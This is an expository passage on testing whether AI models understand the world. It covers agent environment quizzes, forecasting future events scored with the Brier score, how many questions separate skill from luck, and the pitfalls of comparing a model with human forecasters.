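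An agent's success at tasks also doesn't always reflect how well it knows its environment. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a study that gave agents tasks and then quizzed them about the environment. As the tasks got harder, the success rate fell sharply, but the quiz scores stayed fairly steady. The survey concludes that an agent may complete tasks without understanding its environment. However, the results it describes are better evidence that an agent can know its environment and still fail at a task.

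### Forecasts of events

An election, unlike a program, can't be run again, and its result isn't known until it is over. A model that forecasts an event before it happens can't have memorised the outcome. Testing a model on past events is riskier, even with a search tool limited to older pages, because someone may have edited an old page after the event.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score,

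$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this rewards a forecaster for giving the probability it actually has. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecast of 30% has a better expected score than any other.

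It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck, so one correct election call is little evidence that a model forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and another says 60% about a series of unrelated events that each really have a 70% chance. The first forecaster's squared error is lower by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The first forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 questions.

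In a comparison with human forecasters, the model and the forecasters should get the same questions at the same time, and the model must not be able to copy the forecasters' answers. A model that can read betting odds may match the best forecasters by repeating the odds, as a human predictor would.

Beating individual people isn't conclusive either. If one person says 90%, another says 50% and the true chance is 70%, someone who averages their opinions does better than both. A model trained on what many people write could gain from this effect without knowing anything they don't. A model that beat the combined human forecast over hundreds of questions, especially where the two disagree, would be stronger evidence. It would support the accuracy claim and show that the model does more than repeat a consensus. Researchers would still have to examine the model's internals to find out whether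 its forecasts come from a world model.

A tester could run the same kind of test with a pressure cooker instead of waiting for an election. They could choose a height on a mountain and a valve setting, then record the model's prediction before lighting the stove.
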